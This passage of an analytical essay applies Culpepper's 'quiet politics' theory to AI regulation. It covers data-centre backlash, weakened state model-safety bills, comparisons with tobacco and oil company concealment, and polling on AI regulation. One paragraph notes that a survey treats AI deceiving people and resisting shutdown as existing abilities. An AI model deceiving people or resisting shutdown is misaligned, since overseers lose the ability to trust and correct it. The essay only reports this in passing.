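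Culpepper's main evidence is about hostile takeovers, in which a buyer takes control of a company against its managers' wishes. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan ended up with very different takeover rules. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's book, managers of large firms got the rules they wanted in all four countries, often against substantial political opposition. Which party was in government made little difference.

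In the Netherlands, for example, a former chief executive chaired a 1997 committee on how companies should govern themselves. Companies, pension funds and the stock exchange had seats, but unions did not. The committee made 40 voluntary recommendations, which companies mostly ignored. Finance scholars treat this as a failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that the managers kept their defences against takeovers, which they wanted most.

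Executive pay is Culpepper's main example of a loud issue. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) describes how Swiss campaigners launched a popular initiative against "fat-cat salaries" after the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001 and the public learned how much its managers had earned. Business opposed the initiative, but 67.9% of voters approved it in 2013.

The Swiss vote fits the theory, but the scandal that drew attention to executive pay also discredited the people defending it. Managers might have lost even if the subject had become prominent in some other way. Pay is also much easier to understand than takeover law, and harder to justify to people who earn less.

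Businesses sometimes win policy disputes even when the public is paying attention. Morgan and Ibsen cite a study of German banks that campaigned publicly against EU rules on how much capital they had to hold. The banks persuaded other businesses and unions that the rules would reduce lending to small firms, and the EU loosened the rules. Swiss business groups also helped defeat a proposed inheritance tax by warning that investors would leave.

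Culpepper later added, in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), that leaving a quiet issue to experts favours business unless businesses disagree. AI companies disagree about preemption and who should audit their models, so low attention may help whichever company has the best access rather than the industry as a whole.

### Data centres became a loud issue

Data centres come close to a natural test of the theory, because public attention to them rose quickly. A decade ago, states were competing to attract them (Hallas, 2026, *'Sea change' in data center sentiment poses test for developers*). Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that by March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of all Americans strongly opposed it. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant.

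New York responded in July with a one-year moratorium on new data centres, and *'I wouldn't call it panic'* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported fears in the industry that Democrats elsewhere would follow. In September, *States That Gave Data Centers Billions in Tax Breaks* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that Amazon, Meta and Google could lose tax exemptions meant to last decades. Voters in eight states faced 41 ballot measures in November on banning or restricting data centres, according to *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash* (Merino, 2026).

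Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). That is nearly five times what AI super PACs spent on congressional races. Of 34 winning candidates for governor, 32 supported stronger regulation or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. One of them, the Democrat David Crowley of Wisconsin, had opposed a moratorium until a Republican opponent pressured him. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked for clear rules.

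The companies had less success once voters cared, though they were as rich as before. But data centres had also grown larger and electricity had become more expensive, so voters had more to object to and were also more aware of it. Most of the governors' positions are still promises, and the companies may do better when legislators write the details.

The backlash was mostly about the data centres themselves. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth mentioned traffic, land use and other effects on local life. Only a minority mentioned AI itself. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) shows that opposition grew by 12 percentage points between early spring and summer, while views of AI's effect on the country and of AI regulation barely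 changed. A company can therefore face strong opposition to its data centre while the public pays very little attention to the model it trains there.

ABC News also notes that data centres weren't among the top issues for most voters. Culpepper's definition of salience is based on the average voter, so it may miss part of what happened. A few hundred residents who care mainly about data centres can frighten a county board, even if most people in the state are more concerned about inflation.

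### Rules on models stayed quiet

Most disputes about how companies test and report on their models have had no such audience. Shortly before California passed SB 53, legislators removed the bill's requirement for outside audits. In New York, negotiators dropped the RAISE Act's ban on dangerous releases and cut its maximum fines by 90%. These changes helped the companies, and none seems likely to feature in a television advertisement.

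New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, though, so companies didn't get everything they might have wanted. They also failed to persuade the Senate to block state AI laws in 2025. Few voters were following that vote, but governors, attorneys general and child-safety groups were. Organised opponents can partly make up for an inattentive public. SB 1047 received far more press coverage than most state bills and was still vetoed.

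The contrast with data centres may have another explanation. Opponents of a data centre want things to stay as they are, while people who want rules for models need a legislature to act. Research on lobbying has found that the side defending existing policy usually has the advantage. This can't be the whole explanation, because moratoriums and the repeal of tax breaks also required governments to act, and some governments did so within months.

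### What tobacco and oil companies hid

Low attention could help AI companies even if they did nothing to cause it. To show that they caused it, critics would need evidence like the evidence against tobacco and oil companies.

In 1954 American cigarette makers questioned the link between smoking and cancer, and promised research, in a statement published in hundreds of newspapers. Lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. In one from 1969, an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking.

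Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes (2017) compared what the oil company ExxonMobil wrote about climate change in private and in public. About 80% of its internal documents that took a position acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, while 81% of its paid editorials in the New York Times expressed doubt. ExxonMobil disputes that it misled anyone.

In both cases, researchers or courts could compare what a company knew with what it told the public. No comparable collection of documents exists for AI companies and AGI. Unlike the cigarette makers, several AI company leaders have publicly warned of the danger. In 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

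Jensen Huang's claim that there is no chance of AI ending the world by 2030 sounds more like the tobacco companies' denials. But it would be deceptive only if he privately believed otherwise, and nobody has produced evidence that he did.

The closest parallels concern more immediate harms. In 2025 Reuters obtained internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. OpenAI's old agreements with departing staff, under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company, could also have kept information from the public.

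A company could also warn about AI in general while hiding a bad test result for a particular model. Executives' speeches about extinction therefore don't show whether a company is hiding results. Regulators and journalists looking for concealment should compare each model's internal test results with the published ones.

The lack of damning documents is only weak evidence that none exist, because the tobacco papers took about 40 years to come out. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI companies are or aren't hiding important evidence of danger, and that if they were, there is a 30% chance it would have leaked by now. Without a leak, the probability of concealment falls only from 50% to

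(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 41%

Companies can also influence what people pay attention to without hiding anything. Heinrich, in *Beyond formal politics*, calls this "epistemic business power", which means using communication to shape which issues and solutions policymakers, experts, the media and the public consider. Build American AI's advertisements fit this description, but so do Amodei's essays, which probably made more people aware of the danger.

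### Ordinary reasons for not knowing

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs argued that it is rational for most voters to stay ignorant about most policies. Suppose one candidate's AI policy would be worth $10,000 more to you than the other's, and your vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the election. Voting for the right candidate is then worth one cent to you on average. If studying AI policy would take ten hours and has a 10% chance of changing your vote, those ten hours of study are worth a tenth of a cent.

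One vote is unlikely to change a national election, so voters have little reason to learn about policy. This explains much public ignorance that no interest group has funded. In 2022, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 47% of Americans could name all three branches of their government, although no industry was trying to hide this information. The same reasoning helps explain the data-centre protests, since someone who speaks at a county meeting has a much better chance of affecting the result than a voter in a national election.

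People know a lot about football, which Downs's theory doesn't explain. They also learn things because they enjoy them or keep coming across them, so news coverage matters. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972) found that undecided voters in one North Carolina town ranked the issues of the 1968 election almost exactly as the news media did. Editors may have been covering what voters already cared about, but in later experiments Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder changed what people saw on television news and found that the viewers' priorities shifted.

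AGI also competes with more immediate worries. In a 2026 trial, Social Change Lab, a British research group, measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Environmental harms scored 100 on the group's index, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The index is relative, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act.

People seldom have a reason to think about AGI. The vagueness of the term is a further obstacle, but it can't be the main one, because people understand the idea well enough to readily give opinions when pollsters describe it in plain language.

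These explanations could account for most of the ignorance, though they don't rule out a contribution from the companies. More Americans now see AI as a priority, which also makes it hard to believe that a campaign of silence has succeeded. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who chose AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, then to 16% in September and 21% in October.

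AI gained four points in eight months and another ten in the next two, when company leaders were publicly calling for a slowdown. Candidates were also running ads about data centres at the time, so the leaders' warnings may explain only part of the increase.

### What the public wants

Large majorities of Americans want more regulation of AI. In a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 people in October, 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 73% of people who use AI every day (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). The Annenberg and Navigator surveys also found that majorities in both parties favoured regulation.

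Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute asked about stronger measures:

| View | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government does too little to regulate AI | Millman, October 2026 | 76% |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 68% |
| There should be more regulation of AI | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 66% |
| Advanced AI development should be slow and heavily regulated | Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Nearly 75% |
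| Development should pause immediately until companies prove it safe | Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Just under 67% |
| Nobody should ever develop superhuman AI | Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 30% |

The figure for a pause is hard to interpret because respondents could support several approaches at once. Regulating AI like ordinary software was more popular than a pause. If nearly two-thirds of respondents supported each, at least a quarter must have supported both, even though software companies don't have to prove that a product is safe before they start work on it. Many respondents seem to have approved of any approach that sounded responsible.

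Even small differences in the answers a poll offers can affect its results. In early spring, Annenberg found that 49% of people opposed local data centres, while Gallup found 71%. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed them, and about 30% did. The two results would agree if roughly three-quarters of that group would have opposed data centres when forced to choose.

Polls by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, and Navigator, which advises progressive campaigners, found about as much support for regulation as university researchers did. Sponsors can influence results more by choosing which questions to ask. A group that wants a pause can ask about safety, and a company that wants preemption can ask whether people prefer one national standard or 50 different state laws. Both might get a large majority, even from the same people.

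### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

In October, 21% of Americans put AI among their top five priorities, level with crime and taxes. Rising prices came first, chosen by 61%, while 44% picked the economy and employment and 41% picked healthcare. In Gallup's polling, voters' leading priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

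Politicians respond to what they believe voters care about, so their staff's impressions also matter. In Punchbowl News' spring survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues. They may have changed their minds after the summer's protests and the election.

If public attention to AI keeps growing, companies may lose some of the advantage of quiet politics, but supporters of regulation won't necessarily win. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in September that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. A prominent issue that divides the parties can produce deadlock in Congress, which would suit companies that want no new federal rules.

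Neither party has earned much trust on AI yet. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on the subject, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

### Does knowing more change people's minds?

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who knew more about what AI can do were more worried about it. Among those who scored highest on its test of knowledge about AI's abilities, 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers.

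Low scorers may have paid less attention and skipped more questions, but this can't fully explain the difference, because it would have lowered their agreement with everything, risks and benefits alike. Averaged over the survey's six risks of superhuman AI, high scorers were about 25 points more likely than low scorers to call a risk a good reason against development. Averaged over the six benefits, they were only about eight points more likely to call one a good reason in favour.

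But the result doesn't show that learning about AI makes people worried. High scorers were older, richer and more likely to have a degree, and any of these differences could affect their opinions. Worried people may also read more about AI. And the test favours pessimists. It counts "AI can already do this" as the right answer for deceiving people and resisting shutdown, so someone who assumed the worst would get both right without knowing anything about the research.

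People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to leaving decisions to the companies, as were people who work on AI. Support for unrestricted development was 46% in the first group and 52% in the second, but regulation was still more popular with both.

Self-described experts may be right, or they may earn their living from AI. Enthusiasm for AI could also lead people to use it often and then to feel like experts. Some may not be experts at all, since people who click through surveys for money sometimes claim unlikely qualifications. In one odd result that supports this suspicion, about 36% of self-described experts expected someone or something to prevent the development of superhuman AI, compared with 15% of people who did well on the test.

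Annenberg found a similar pattern for use. Only 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for party, age, education and other characteristics. Once they accounted for use, how much people had heard about AI made no difference. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. Opposition to local data centres varied little with use, at 64% among non-users and 60% among heavy users.

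An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching a random half of a group what current models can do, testing everyone's knowledge, and asking them all about policy several months later. Hoes and Gilardi have come closest to this, but they showed people headlines and measured their worries, so their experiments are more informative about persuasion than about knowledge.

### Judging AI policy without knowing the term

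People don't need to know what AGI stands for to have sensible views about it, just as someone who can't explain how an aircraft stays up can reasonably want it independently inspected. According to Labow, about eight in ten Americans think the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control. Navigator asked Americans whom they trusted to regulate AI, allowing up to three answers, and 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. These are coherent preferences about accountability, and more technical knowledge wouldn't obviously improve them.

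But such preferences are compatible with very different laws. A person who wants AI under human control hasn't said whether a safety law should apply to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations or 10^26, or whether states may go further than Congress. Leading the Future promises "smart guardrails" and Public First wants stronger ones, so both can claim to represent the two-thirds who want more regulation. Politicians can also answer a vague demand with a weak measure, such as a voluntary accord, and most voters won't know what it leaves out.

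Voters who know little about a policy can sometimes rely on knowing which side an industry supports. In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated ballot measures on insurance. The political scientist Arthur Lupia (1994) surveyed people as they left the polls and found that those who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like the best-informed voters. Insurers spent over $60 million on the campaign and still lost on the measure that mattered most to them.

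A vested interest that takes a public position can therefore help people who know little else decide how to vote. This shortcut is harder to use on AI, because OpenAI's president and Anthropic have funded opposing campaigns, and a voter who distrusts both can't tell which side to take. It doesn't help when legislators quietly remove an audit requirement from a bill, because the public doesn't vote on that change.
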